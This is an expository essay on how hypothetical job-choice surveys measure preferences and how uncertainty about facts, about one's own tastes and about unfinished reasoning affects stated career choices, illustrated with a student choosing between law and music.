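In *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, Wiswall and Zafar (2016) used hypothetical jobs to measure what students want from work. Méango, who reanalysed part of the data, describes a sample of 247 students at New York University. In one set of eight questions, the students divided 100 per cent between three jobs according to how likely they were to choose each one. The jobs differed in pay, hours, future earnings growth and whether part-time work was possible. Another set covered the chance of being fired, the proportion of men in the job and the share of pay that came as a bonus.

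The jobs had no names, so the students couldn't rely on their idea of what lawyers or musicians do. They still had to guess the missing details, but had little reason to guess differently for the first job than for the second. Because each student answered so many questions, Wiswall and Zafar could estimate her tastes separately and see how tastes varied across the group.

On average, women were willing to give up more pay than men for flexible hours and job security, and men were willing to give up more for faster earnings growth. Wiswall and Zafar estimate that these differences explain as much as 25 per cent of the gap in pay between men and women.

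In another version of the paper, *Preference for the Workplace, Human Capital, and Gender*, Wiswall and Zafar report that the students also expected humanities graduates to have shorter hours, more flexibility and more secure jobs than graduates in economics or business. These expectations influenced their choice of subject, and women were more sensitive than men to aspects of a job other than pay. A student may therefore choose history over economics because she expects it to lead to shorter or more flexible working hours.

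### Students in Côte d'Ivoire

In February 2024, interviewers for Méango and Girsberger met 587 final-year students at two highly selective institutions in Côte d'Ivoire and asked each to consider five pairs of named jobs. Each pair had one job in the public sector and one in the private sector.

In the first pair, the jobs had the same salary, 40-hour week, and chances of dismissal and promotion. If students had cared only about these features, they would all have been indifferent, but only a minority answered close to 50 per cent. About 35 per cent of students put their chance of choosing the public job between 15 and 45 per cent, and about 36 per cent put it between 55 and 85 per cent. The median was 55 per cent. Most answers were multiples of ten, with no unusual concentration at 0, 50 or 100. Of all the students, 91 per cent didn't rule out either job.

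Students inferred a lot from the names of the sectors. They thought of private firms as dynamic and better paid but stressful, and of public employment as secure. They broadly agreed about this but disagreed strongly about which kind of job they would rather have.

Méango and Girsberger used the salaries to measure the students' uncertainty without assuming a shape for it. Suppose we raise the private job's monthly salary by 100,000 francs and ask a student how likely she would be to choose that job. She would choose it exactly when the public job's advantage turned out to be worth less to her than the raise, so her answer is the probability she gives to that outcome. By repeating this with different raises, we could trace the whole range of values she considers possible for that advantage.

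No student answered enough questions for the researchers to do this with her answers alone. But because they had assigned the salaries at random, they could combine different students' answers to estimate how these ranges vary across the population. To estimate how people value a particular feature, such as shorter hours, they need two answers from each person, hence the title *Just Ask Them Twice*.

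Méango and Girsberger estimated how much students would value a public job over a private one if both came with the same typical offer. Most students considered a very wide range of values possible. The width of the middle half of these values was between 0.8 and 1.6 times the average salary they expected in the public sector. Because the value depended so much on what they still had to learn, many students could gain a lot by waiting before committing to one sector.

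Students also put a high value on short hours. When Méango and Girsberger raised the public job's week from 41.4 to 45.8 hours in their calculations, the job's value fell by a quarter to a third of the average public salary. That is a large drop for 4.4 extra hours, and it may partly reflect what the students inferred from long hours about the rest of the job.

### Testing the assumed shape of uncertainty

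If resolvable uncertainty has the standard shape, the values a person considers possible must follow a strict pattern. For example, the value she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded must lie twice as far from the middle as the value she thinks has a 25 per cent chance of being exceeded. Méango tested whether answers in four surveys fitted this pattern. He also tested the weaker assumption that uncertainty is symmetrical, so that pleasant and unpleasant surprises of the same size are equally likely.

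| Who answered | What they chose between | Standard shape | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247 students in New York | Unnamed jobs | Does not fit | Fits |
| 587 students in Côte d'Ivoire | A public and a private job | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 1,861 residents of the United States | Staying at home and moving elsewhere | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| About 1,500 students in Arizona | Enrolling and not enrolling during the pandemic | Does not fit | Does not fit |

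Symmetry failed in the three surveys where the options had names or differed in kind. A person may reasonably think that a private job could bring worse surprises than a public one, but she has no reason to think this of "job 1" compared with "job 2". The question "lawyer or musician?" gives only names, so we should expect asymmetric uncertainty there too. We therefore can't assume that the career Ana is more likely to choose is the one she would pick if she had to commit today.

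Méango's tests also rely on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of the features. If a test fails, that assumption, the assumed shape, or both could be wrong. In all three cases, the straight-line equation researchers use to turn percentages into salaries isn't quite accurate.

To see how much this matters, Méango estimated the value of an extra hour of work and of the option to work part-time in the New York data, using both the standard method and the more flexible one from his work with Girsberger. With the flexible method, most people valued the extra hour at between minus 2 and 0 per cent of earnings, and the part-time option at between 0 and 12 per cent. The standard method gave a much wider spread of values, implying that some students would pay to work longer hours and that others would pay to avoid having a part-time option.

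The second set of results is harder to believe, because nobody offered the option of part-time work has to take it. The standard method fits a separate equation to each student's few answers, which could have produced some of the extra variation by chance. So, at least in these data, we should be more cautious about claims that a minority of people have unusual tastes than about the direction of the typical taste.

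### Whether the answers predict what people do

Wiswall and Zafar surveyed their students again four years after graduation. They found that the preferences they had measured at university, using hypothetical questions, were related to the jobs the students later held.

This doesn't show whether the percentages were accurate. To check that, we would have to find everyone who had put their chance of taking a certain kind of job at 70 per cent, and see whether about 70 per cent of them took it. Even then, some might have wanted the job but failed to get an offer. Hypothetical questions are useful partly because they remove the influence employers have on where people end up working.

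Méango and Girsberger's results allow a rougher comparison. If the students' expectations are right on average, about 43 per cent of them should end up preferring a typical public job to a typical private one. The public sector's share of formal paid employment among university-educated people in Côte d'Ivoire is close to that, at about half. But that figure includes people who found their jobs years ago and people who didn't attend elite institutions, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

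Méango and Girsberger also show how much such predictions depend on whether people's expectations are correct. If students are too optimistic about what they will learn about public jobs, the share who end up preferring one could be as low as about 20 per cent. To employ 1 per cent more of these students, private firms would have to raise their total wage bill by 2.3 per cent if the students' expectations are accurate, but by only 1.7 per cent if they are too optimistic.

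### Correcting what people believe

A researcher who thinks someone's answer depends on a mistaken belief can correct the belief and ask again. Kettlewell and colleagues mention studies that use choice probabilities in this way, including a 2015 study by Wiswall and Zafar of how students choose a university subject.

Information experiments address a problem with comparing different people, which is that those who expect to earn more from a job may also like it more. Suppose Ana expects to earn little as a musician and puts her chance of choosing law at 75 per cent, while Ben expects to earn €10,000 more than she does from music and puts his chance of choosing law at 30 per cent. Ben may expect to earn more because he is a better player, and he may have become a better player because he loves music. The difference between their answers would then reflect his love of music as well as their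 expected earnings, so attributing it all to earnings would overstate how much money matters to them.

Now suppose we show Ana reliable figures on what musicians earn. She realises she was too pessimistic and raises her own expected earnings from music by €10,000. When we ask again, she puts her chance of choosing law at 56 per cent. Her log odds have fallen from 1.10 to about 0.25, a change of 0.85. Her taste for performing hasn't changed, so it cancels out when we subtract one log odds from the other. We can attribute the change to her new belief about earnings, and we get the same estimate of how she responds to money as we did from hypothetical salaries.

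The researcher has to ask about Ana's beliefs as well as her choices, both before and after giving her the figures. If her answer stayed at 75 per cent, she might not care much about money, but she might also have known the figures already or decided they don't apply to a player of her ability. If her answer changed, the researcher would need to know whether she had revised only her expected earnings or had also come to expect steadier work.

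## Uncertainty about one's own tastes

Suppose Ana knows exactly how both careers would go, including her salary, her hours and whether she would win an orchestra seat. She may still not know which she wants, because she can't tell how much she would enjoy drafting contracts or playing the same symphony for the fortieth time. This is taste uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how much she values, or will value, an outcome whose other features she knows. *Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) gives the example of a buyer who has the full specifications of a Porsche and a Ferrari but isn't sure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort.

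Ana may already have a taste she hasn't discovered. Perhaps she would love arguing a case in court, and an afternoon at a mock trial would show her. She may also be unsure about a taste she will have later whichever career she picks, such as how much she will value free evenings at forty. Or the career itself may change what she likes. After ten years in an orchestra she would probably care about details of a performance that she can't hear now, and after ten years in law she might take pleasure in a well-drafted contract. Bradley and Drechsler find it implausible that someone choosing between the violin and fencing is trying to work out what her tastes are, because whichever she takes up will teach her to appreciate the skills it involves.

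Ana can discover an existing taste by trying things out, and she can wait to see how her tastes change with age. Neither will reveal a taste that only the career would give her. (She may also hesitate because she hasn't finished thinking, or because she has no ranking to find, but those are separate problems.)

### Averaging over possible tastes

The standard treatment is to regard Ana's taste as one more unknown fact about the world. We list the tastes she might turn out to have, give each a probability, and average the utility of each career over them. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have a lawyer's taste or a musician's taste:

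| Ana's taste | Chance | Utility of law | Utility of music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's taste | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Musician's taste | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 5 | 0.5 |

Given these figures, she should say "lawyer". She would give the same answer if she were certain she would find law moderately enjoyable and music dull.

If her career shapes her taste, the probabilities must depend on the career she chooses. Suppose practising law would give her a lawyer's taste with probability 0.8, and playing music would give her a musician's taste with probability 0.8. Law is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and music is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

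### Keeping both careers open

People who don't know what they will want have a reason to avoid committing themselves. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied choices between sets of options, which economists now call menus. The person first chooses a menu and later picks one option from it.

Suppose Ana will find out whether she has a lawyer's taste or a musician's before she must pick a career. With only law on her menu, she expects 5, and with only music, 0.5. With both, she will pick the career that matches her taste, so she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, which is more than she expects from either shorter menu.

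If someone already knew how she ranked the careers, a menu would be worth exactly as much to her as the best career on it, and adding a worse one would make no difference. Kreps proved that when someone strictly prefers a combined menu to each of its parts, we can describe her as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. This doesn't prove that she is uncertain, because she might simply like having options.

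So we could ask Ana whether she would pay a small fee to put off the decision. If she knew all the facts and was indifferent between the careers, she would have no reason to pay, because either career alone would be as good as the choice between them. If she is waiting to find out what she likes, she should be willing to pay up to 0.5 units. A forced choice can't distinguish these two states of mind. But we would have to be sure that she wasn't waiting for ordinary information, such as a teacher's opinion of her playing, which also makes delay valuable.

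Some people prefer fewer options. Ana might sell her violin on the first day of law school because she expects to be tempted to practise when she should be studying. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model to allow for this preference.

### Trying the riskier career first

People can often find out whether they like a job only by doing it. In *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979), Boyan Jovanovic built a model in which nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job. She and her employer learn this more precisely the longer she stays, and bad matches end. Miller (1984) used the same reasoning to study choices between occupations in *Job Matching and Occupational Choice*. Jovanovic's model is about productivity, but the reasoning also applies to enjoyment.

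Suppose Ana has done enough holiday work in a law firm to know that a year of law is worth 50 to her. She has never played music professionally. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would love it, at 90 a year, and a 70 per cent chance that she would dislike it, at 20 a year. On average music is worth 41 a year, so she expects to enjoy law more. After one year of playing she would know whether she loved it, and she could go back to law if she didn't.

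| Plan | First year | Each later year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law throughout | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Music first, then whichever she likes better | 41 | 62 | 599 |

If Ana starts in music, she can expect an average of 62 units a year after the first year (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50). She gives up 9 units in the first year and gains an average of 12 in every year after that. Starting in law would tell her nothing new about her tastes, since she already knows how much she likes it. She should therefore start in music, even though she expects to prefer law and has a 70 per cent chance of returning to it.

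An economist who inferred Ana's favourite career from her occupation at twenty-three would probably be wrong. An interviewer could make the same mistake if Ana understood "lawyer or musician?" as a question about what to do next. Her plan to start with music depends on being able to go back to law. If she would permanently lose her place at law school by taking a year away, ten years of music would be worth only 410 on average, and she should start in law.

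According to Aspen Gorry, Miller's model and an earlier one by Johnson generally imply that when two occupations have the same expected returns, young workers should try the riskier one first, because doing so lets them find out faster where they are productive. Gorry also reports that Jovanovic and Nyarko objected in 1997 that people actually start with simple tasks and work their way up. Ana, for example, might teach beginners before she auditions for an orchestra. Her first job would then depend on what she was ready for, so it too would be weak evidence of what she likes best.

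According to *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, a typical young man has seven employers in his first ten years of work, about two-thirds of his career total. These figures are a good reason not to read much into a first job, but they don't show that people move because they have discovered their tastes. The same research found that wages were the key factor in these moves, and a change of employer needn't be a change of occupation.

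### Comparing the strength of two tastes

Ana's expected utilities of 5 for law and 0.5 for music depend on a comparison that we haven't justified. The numbers for the lawyer's taste describe how she would rank things if she had that taste, and the numbers for the musician's taste do the same for the other. But the unit on each scale is arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the musician's scale by 20:

| Ana's taste | Chance | Utility of law | Utility of music |
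|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's taste | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Musician's taste | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| Expected utility | | 5 | 10 |

Music now wins by 10 to 5. If Ana has a musician's taste, she still prefers music to law and would still make the same choices between gambles. We haven't changed any ranking within either taste, but the recommended career is different. The recommendation switches when we multiply by 10, and the two rankings give us no basis for choosing a number above or below 10.

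The zero points can matter too. If the chance of each taste is the same whichever career she chooses, adding 20 to everything on the musician's scale raises both careers by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. But if playing music makes a musician's taste more likely, music gains more. In the earlier example, where each career produced the matching taste with probability 0.8, law would rise from 8 to 12 and music from 0.8 to 16.8.

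We could require every taste to run from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, which would tie the two careers at 0.5. This assumes that Ana would care equally strongly about the choice whichever taste she had. A person who would mildly prefer law under one taste and be miserable without music under the other shouldn't treat the two careers as equal.

We can use money to compare tastes only if we already know how much money matters under each. Suppose that with a lawyer's taste Ana would need an extra €10,000 a year to accept music, and with a musician's taste she would need an extra €40,000 to accept law. Music then has an average advantage of €15,000. But if a musician's taste would make her care only a fifth as much about money, that €40,000 would matter to her only as much as €8,000 would with a lawyer's taste, and law would come out ahead.

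Ana's preference depends on everything she cares about, including things other than pleasure. She may want to play in an orchestra even if she would often be anxious and tired. If she cared only about pleasure, she could ask how intense it would be in each career, and people have some experience of comparing different kinds of pleasure.

A more promising method is to ask Ana how she now compares combinations of a career and a taste. Suppose she regards both mismatches (law with a musician's taste, and music with a lawyer's taste) as equally bad, and we give them a utility of 0. If she finds law with a lawyer's taste exactly as good as a coin toss between music with a musician's taste and a mismatch, then music with a musician's taste must have twice the utility of law with a lawyer's taste. These utilities are on a single scale because one person makes all the comparisons. But nobody can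 offer her a taste, so we can't test her answers by watching her choose. She may also be comparing lives she can't imagine well, or favouring the one that suits the tastes she has today.

Ana's choices between menus tell us something about the scale, but not enough. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, explains that the standard models can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. With the second set of utilities above, Ana values a menu of law at 5, a menu of music at 10 and a menu of both at 15. Suppose a second woman thinks she has a one in three chance of having a lawyer's taste and a two in three chance of having a musician's, and would get 15 from the matching career in either case. She gives the three menus the same values as Ana does. From these values we can tell that a musician's taste counts for twice as much as a lawyer's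 in both women's plans, but not whether they think it more likely or more important. Sadowski solves this by looking at how choices between menus vary with objective states, which are facts about the world outside the person.

Economists David Ahn and Sarver instead combine choices between menus with the choices people later make from them. If Ana picked music half the time, we would know that she had given each taste an equal chance and that more was at stake under the musician's taste. If she picked it two-thirds of the time, we would conclude that the stakes were equal. This works only if she correctly anticipates her future choices. Ahn and Sarver also study people who completely overlook a taste they later have. In practice, Ana will choose a career only once or twice, so we would have to observe many people and assume that they shared her tastes and beliefs.

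### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that Ana could even begin these calculations. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you what something is like and you couldn't have learned this any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what you care about. Falling in love for the first time often does both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, but we can apply her argument to Ana's choice:

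1. To choose rationally, in the way people normally hope to, Ana must judge from her own point of view how much she would value each outcome.
2. How much she would value a life in music depends largely on what that life would be like for her.
3. She can't know what it would be like until she has lived it, and other people's descriptions can't tell her.
4. She therefore can't give a life in music a utility, and without one she can't calculate its expected utility.
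5. The career would also change what she values, so even if she could foresee her feelings, she wouldn't know whether to go by her present values or her later ones.

Paul concludes that people can't make transformative choices rationally in this way. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes the difficulty as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of the experience. She allows exceptions when another desire can guide the choice, such as a strong desire for a new experience or, in the case of parenthood, a desire for an heir. If Ana says "musician" because she wants to discover what the life is like, her answer reveals curiosity but very little about how much she expects to enjoy music.

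The claim that Ana can't know what a life in music would be like seems too strong. She already plays, and she can spend a summer with a youth orchestra. Like most people choosing between careers, she has some of the relevant knowledge but not all of it.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, points out that Paul's argument applies only to one conception of decision theory, on which Ana should consult her utilities to decide what to prefer or to justify her choice afterwards. Many decision theorists think instead that preferences come first and that utilities merely summarise them. On this view, Ana can have a utility for music without knowing what it is like, if she has suitable preferences.

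Pettigrew replies on behalf of that view with the averaging method from the start of this section. We divide each possible state of the world into several, one for each utility function Ana might have. She only has to list the numbers each function assigns and judge how likely she is to have that function, so she doesn't have to imagine the feelings behind it. In a later paper, Pettigrew calls this the Fine-Graining Response and notes that several other philosophers have replied to Paul in similar ways.

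Paul objects that the probabilities would have to come from evidence about other people, and that a choice based on them wouldn't be authentic. She compares it to following a moral code or the wishes of a group whose values you don't share. Pettigrew thinks the comparison fails. In his example, 70 per cent of a large random sample say that being a parent has a high utility for them. With no other evidence, he might put his own chance of feeling that way at 70 per cent. But if he learned that their values differed drastically from his in every other part of life, he would stop relying on their answers. He was using those answers to find out about himself, so he wasn't simply deferring to the majority.

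This seems right, although evidence about careers is harder to use than evidence from a random sample. If 70 per cent of musicians love their work, that may be because people who expected to love it became musicians and those who hated it left. Even a perfect survey would not solve the problem of scale. Ana might learn that she has a 70 per cent chance of loving music and a 70 per cent chance of loving law, but still not know which she would love more, and Pettigrew's method requires her to know this.

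Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, emphasise that Paul's conclusion that transformative choices can't be rational depends on assuming what she regards as our culture's paradigm of rational decision-making. We could instead reject that paradigm. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts that her approach contains an important grain of truth for a narrow set of cases where no important objective values are at stake, such as trying a new food in a safe environment. Large choices about how to live are different. Ana might value legal work because it would keep tenants from losing their homes, and she can judge how much that matters to her without knowing how it feels to be a lawyer. The more weight she gives to such things, the less Paul's argument threatens her choice.

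### Giving weight to later values

Paul's point about changing values remains even if Ana can predict exactly how she will feel. Suppose that we have solved the problem of scale, and that today she rates a life in law 40 and a life in music 60. She would come to rate her life 90 if she became a lawyer and 70 if she became a musician. She would be glad of her choice either way.

Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted sum of the values she has at different times. If w is the weight on her later values and 1 − w the weight on her present ones, then

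law = (1 − w) × 40 + w × 90 = 40 + 50w

music = (1 − w) × 60 + w × 70 = 60 + 10w

Law ranks higher when w is greater than one half. Two people with Ana's present tastes and the same accurate forecasts could therefore give opposite answers, because one puts more weight on her future self than the other does.

Pettigrew leaves open how someone in Ana's position should choose the weight. He considers giving less weight to later values the more they differ from present ones. This would let a left-wing voter disregard the right-wing views she may hold in old age. But it could also lead someone to decide against having children only because parents value family time more than she does now, and Pettigrew thinks something would then have gone wrong. Asking which values she would like to have doesn't help, because becoming a parent would probably change that answer too.

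### Whether tastes are facts about the world

In the standard treatment, uncertainty about taste is a kind of uncertainty about the world. Bradley and Drechsler question this. They distinguish four types of uncertainty, which we can illustrate with Ana's choice:

| Type | What she doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Which possible state of the world is the actual one | Whether the government has decided to cut legal aid |
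| Option uncertainty | What an act would lead to in a given state | Whether moving to Vienna would get her more auditions |
| Ethical uncertainty | How much value to give a consequence | How much an orchestra seat matters to her |
| State-space uncertainty | What the possible states are | Which new kinds of work might exist in twenty years |

Uncertainty about one's own tastes is a kind of ethical uncertainty, a term Bradley and Drechsler use for uncertainty about anything that matters to a person, moral or not.

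They think we can sometimes plausibly treat a taste as a fact about the person. There may be a fact about whether the car buyer prefers speed to safety, even if she needs a few test drives to find out. The same goes for Ana if she would already enjoy arguing in court. If the career would create the taste, there is no such fact about her present self, but there may be one about what she would come to like if she chose law. In the table, uncertainty about what she would come to like counts as option uncertainty. She could resolve it and still not know how much weight to give her later values.

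Ana may also be unsure what she *should* care about. Bradley and Drechsler give the example of whether it is more important to help a friend or to further one's own interests. Similarly, Ana may know that disappointing her parents would upset her, but be unsure how much that should count. Predicting her future feelings wouldn't settle that question.

Bradley and Drechsler argue that even when we can turn one type of uncertainty into another, doing so makes it more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from one part of a carpet to another and ending up with a bigger pile. Once we treat Ana's tastes as facts, she has to assign probabilities to them, and she has much less evidence about what she will enjoy at forty than about a solicitor's usual salary.

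If Ana's uncertainty is mild, Bradley and Drechsler see no need for a new theory, because her preferences will already reflect it. For example, someone who isn't sure which of two goods is better may prefer a mix of both to only one, and Ana might prefer a part-time legal job that left her free to play at weekends. If the uncertainty is severe, they suggest representing it with a set of utility functions. She would discard functions from the set as experience or further thought ruled them out.

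Suppose Ana can't say how strong a musician's taste would be, and accepts any multiple of the original scale from 1 to 20. Law is worth 5, and music is worth anything from 0.5 to 10. Bradley and Drechsler mention several ways to reduce such a range to a single number, without choosing between them. If Ana uses the lowest value, music is worth 0.5 and she should say "lawyer". If she treats every multiple as equally likely and uses the average, music is worth 5.25 and she should say "musician".

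## Not having worked out the answer

Suppose Ana has settled every utility and probability in the first example but hasn't yet worked out the averages. If an interviewer asks her to choose now, she may think of the orchestra and say "musician". If she spent a minute calculating, she would find that law is worth 45 and music 36. She would then say "lawyer", although she would have learned nothing new about either career or what she likes.

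Ana's problem was computational uncertainty, meaning she had not finished working out what her own beliefs and tastes implied. Few people keep their tastes as numbers, so in practice she would have to imagine working days, remember how she felt after concerts and weigh one consideration against another. This takes much longer than multiplying numbers and is easier to get wrong.

### Knowing a fact without knowing what follows from it

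According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory has complete information about her options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can work out which is best, however hard that is. Real people aren't like this, and they aren't logically omniscient, which is philosophers' term for knowing everything that follows from what one knows. Lipman (1991) points out in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* that a person can know the axioms of set theory and the rules of logic without knowing all the theorems.

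Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a choice between $100 and a closed box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1, and otherwise it holds $200. If the digit isn't a 1, anyone who knows what a square root is has enough information to deduce that the box holds $200. In the usual theory, a rational person therefore takes the box without hesitation, but a real person would treat it as a gamble.

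L. J. Savage, who developed the standard theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities, pointed out this problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox.

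The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in the same year. In standard probability theory, a person must give every logical truth a probability of 1. Hacking suggested that she doesn't have to do this until she knows that it is a logical truth. Before she computes the digit, she can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a 10 per cent chance, even though nine of them are mathematically impossible.

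Lipman's models use the same idea. They include what the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called "impossible possible worlds", logically inconsistent worlds that a person hasn't yet ruled out. Before Ana does her sum, one of these is a world in which her own figures make music worth more than law. In the models, thinking consists of discovering that such worlds are impossible.

Adding every impossible world to the standard theory would be awkward. To model someone who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, Lipman would need at least 100,000 states of the world, and would have to assume that a person with limited reasoning can compare a vast number of extra gambles. That person would also need sensible preferences about logically impossible situations. For example, Lipman asks what the person should choose on learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more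 than a.

In the 1999 paper, he therefore starts from a person's preferences and adds only the impossible worlds needed to explain them. He identifies these worlds from cases where logically equivalent pieces of information lead to different choices. For example, Ana might accept a job that pays €3,000 a month for a sixty-hour week and reject one that pays about €11.50 an hour for the same week. These are the same offer, but she hasn't done the division. We can represent her as thinking that one description could be true and the other false.

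Lipman's model can't represent someone who runs out of time. In the model, if Ana can deduce a second fact from a first, and a third from the second, she must also be able to deduce the third from the first. Someone who has ten seconds to answer a survey question often has time for only one of those steps, and so would violate this condition.

### Deciding how long to think

A person who wants as much money as possible on average, and who thinks all ten digits are equally likely, should take the box over the $100, because the box is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 to her. If she could compute the digit first, she would take the $100 whenever the box was empty, and would expect 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $100 = $190. The computation is therefore worth up to $10 to her.

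The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will affect what the person does. His proof concerns evidence about the world, but the box shows how the same reasoning can apply to the result of a calculation. Thinking usually takes time and effort, and Good also argued that a rational person should take this into account.

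To do that, she needs to know how long the computation will take. She could study methods for computing square roots, but that also takes time, so she must decide whether it is worth it, and then how long to spend on that decision. Ana faces the same regress if she asks how much thought to give to her career. It seems inconsistent to assume that she can't easily find the best career but can easily find the best way of looking for it.

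Lipman offered a solution in 1991. He lists a person's possible actions, then the ways she could think about those actions, then the ways she could choose between ways of thinking, and so on. At each stage he also includes her uncertainty about the new options. He proves that if the theorist continues long enough, possibly beyond every finite stage, the list will include every way of thinking about everything on it. We can then assume that she picks whichever item on the list looks best to her. She doesn't have to go through the stages herself, since they are only the theorist's way of describing her situation.

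The proof shows that such a list exists without showing how to construct it. Lipman also doesn't explain how Ana forms her first impressions of the options. No procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so she can never remove every doubt. She may have good reasons to stop thinking and say "lawyer" even if she has no proof that she has thought for the right length of time. Her answer means that law looked best when she stopped.

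### A model of repeated estimates

Suppose that law is better for Ana by 0.3 units, given everything she believes and cares about. Each time she thinks the choice through, she arrives at an estimate of this difference. Her estimates are right on average, but each has a standard error of 1, which means that errors of about one unit are typical. She averages her estimates and says "lawyer" if the average is above zero. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then after n rounds

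chance of "lawyer" = Φ(0.3 × √n)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Rounds of thought | Standard error of the average | Chance of "lawyer" | Chance that two separate attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 62% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 93% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Ana prefers law by the same amount in every row, and only her answers change. If 1,000 people shared her preference and each thought about it once, about 380 would say "musician". A researcher who assumed that their answers matched their preferences would report that 38 per cent of them prefer music, although all of them prefer law.

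The last column shows that even with a complete and stable ranking, Ana would contradict herself almost half the time if she thought the choice through on Monday and again on Thursday, starting afresh each time. A defender of the completeness axiom can therefore explain many of the reversals that Tversky observed without treating them as evidence of incomplete preferences.

More thought helps this much only if the errors are independent. Ana might overlook the same thing every time, such as how much she would dislike travelling. If everyone in the group of 1,000 had such a persistent error, varying from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5, the share saying "lawyer" would not rise above 73 per cent however long they thought. Ana might then learn more from talking to a friend, who would probably overlook different things.

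The model also shows why it is hard to decide when to stop. After one round, Ana has a 38 per cent chance of choosing wrongly and losing 0.3 units, for an average loss of about 0.11. After 25 rounds the average loss is 0.02. The extra 24 rounds gain her about 0.09 units, so they are worthwhile only if the effort of each round is equivalent to a loss of less than 0.004 units. But Ana can't do this calculation, because she would have to know that the difference is 0.3, and then she would already have her answer. She can guess the difference, but she must then decide how much effort to put into the guess.

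People don't usually fix the number of rounds in advance. Psychologists often use drift-diffusion models, in which a person keeps adding up her impressions until the total is far enough from zero in either direction. Suppose Ana stops when her running total reaches +3 or −3. If we treat her thinking as continuous, the standard formulas give these results:

| True advantage of law per round | Average rounds before she answers | Chance of "lawyer" |
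|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 86% |
| 1 | 3 | over 99% |

Close choices take longer in this model, and psychologists have often found the same in experiments. So if Ana says "lawyer" only after a long pause, that is some evidence that she finds the careers close, but it is weak because people also differ in how careful they are. Someone who waits for a total of 6 would need about six rounds even if law were better by a full unit, nearly as long as Ana takes with an advantage of 0.3. A pause is more informative if we know how long the same person takes over other questions.

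### Discovering a preference and constructing one

In the model, Ana already has a preference, and thinking helps her discover it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked. How they construct it can depend on the question. In the polluted-beach experiment, which Slovic worked on with Tversky and others, far fewer people favoured the full clean-up when matching than when choosing.

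To see how construction could work, suppose Ana gives law 8 out of 10 for security and 4 for enjoyment, and gives music 3 for security and 8 for enjoyment. She has never considered how much security matters compared with enjoyment. If w is the weight on security and 1 − w the weight on enjoyment, law scores 4 + 4w and music scores 8 − 5w. Law scores higher if w is above about 0.44.

If the interviewer has just asked about rent, Ana might settle on a weight of 0.6, which puts law ahead by 6.4 to 5. If he has just asked about the best concert she ever played in, she might settle on 0.3, which puts music ahead by 6.5 to 5.2. Neither choice need be a mistake, because she had no earlier weight to get wrong. She may then remember the weight she settled on and give the same answer for years. Consistent answers after the first interview therefore don't prove that she had the preference before it.

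Gilboa and colleagues draw a similar distinction, using two terms from Gilboa's earlier work with Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler. Raw preferences exist without any complicated reasoning, like a taste for coffee over tea. In reasoned choice, a person works out what her preferences should be. Gilboa and colleagues have in mind a government official who must set environmental policy and starts with no ranking of the possible policies. For her, they write, "Well-defined preferences are the goal, not the data."

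They also explain how the axioms of decision theory could help her reach that goal. She can treat an axiom as a general rule about all her preferences. If she accepts the whole set, a theorem shows that she should maximise expected utility, but it doesn't determine which utilities or probabilities she should have. She can also use an axiom to derive new preferences from particular ones she already has. Suppose Ana has decided she would rather work in a small legal practice than teach the violin, and rather teach the violin than work in a large law firm. By transitivity, she should also prefer the small practice to the large firm.

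This method can settle many comparisons for Ana, but Gilboa and colleagues warn that it isn't guaranteed to rank everything. She may run out of comparisons she is sure of before she connects "lawyer" with "musician". If she then has to answer, she will need to add something that her existing preferences don't imply, such as a weight on security.

In most career choices, people probably discover some of their preferences and construct others. A student who had forgotten to consider how much she hates early mornings discovers an existing preference when she remembers it. But if she decides that security matters 1.25 times as much as enjoyment, she has probably made up at least part of that number.

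### Measuring whether people know that they are unsure

People can often tell that they haven't worked out the best answer. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measure this awareness. They define cognitive uncertainty as a person's own uncertainty about which decision would maximise her expected utility, given what she knows when she decides. In slides from 2022, they note that people in standard economic models never have such doubts. In most behavioural models, people make mistakes but are never nervous about making them.

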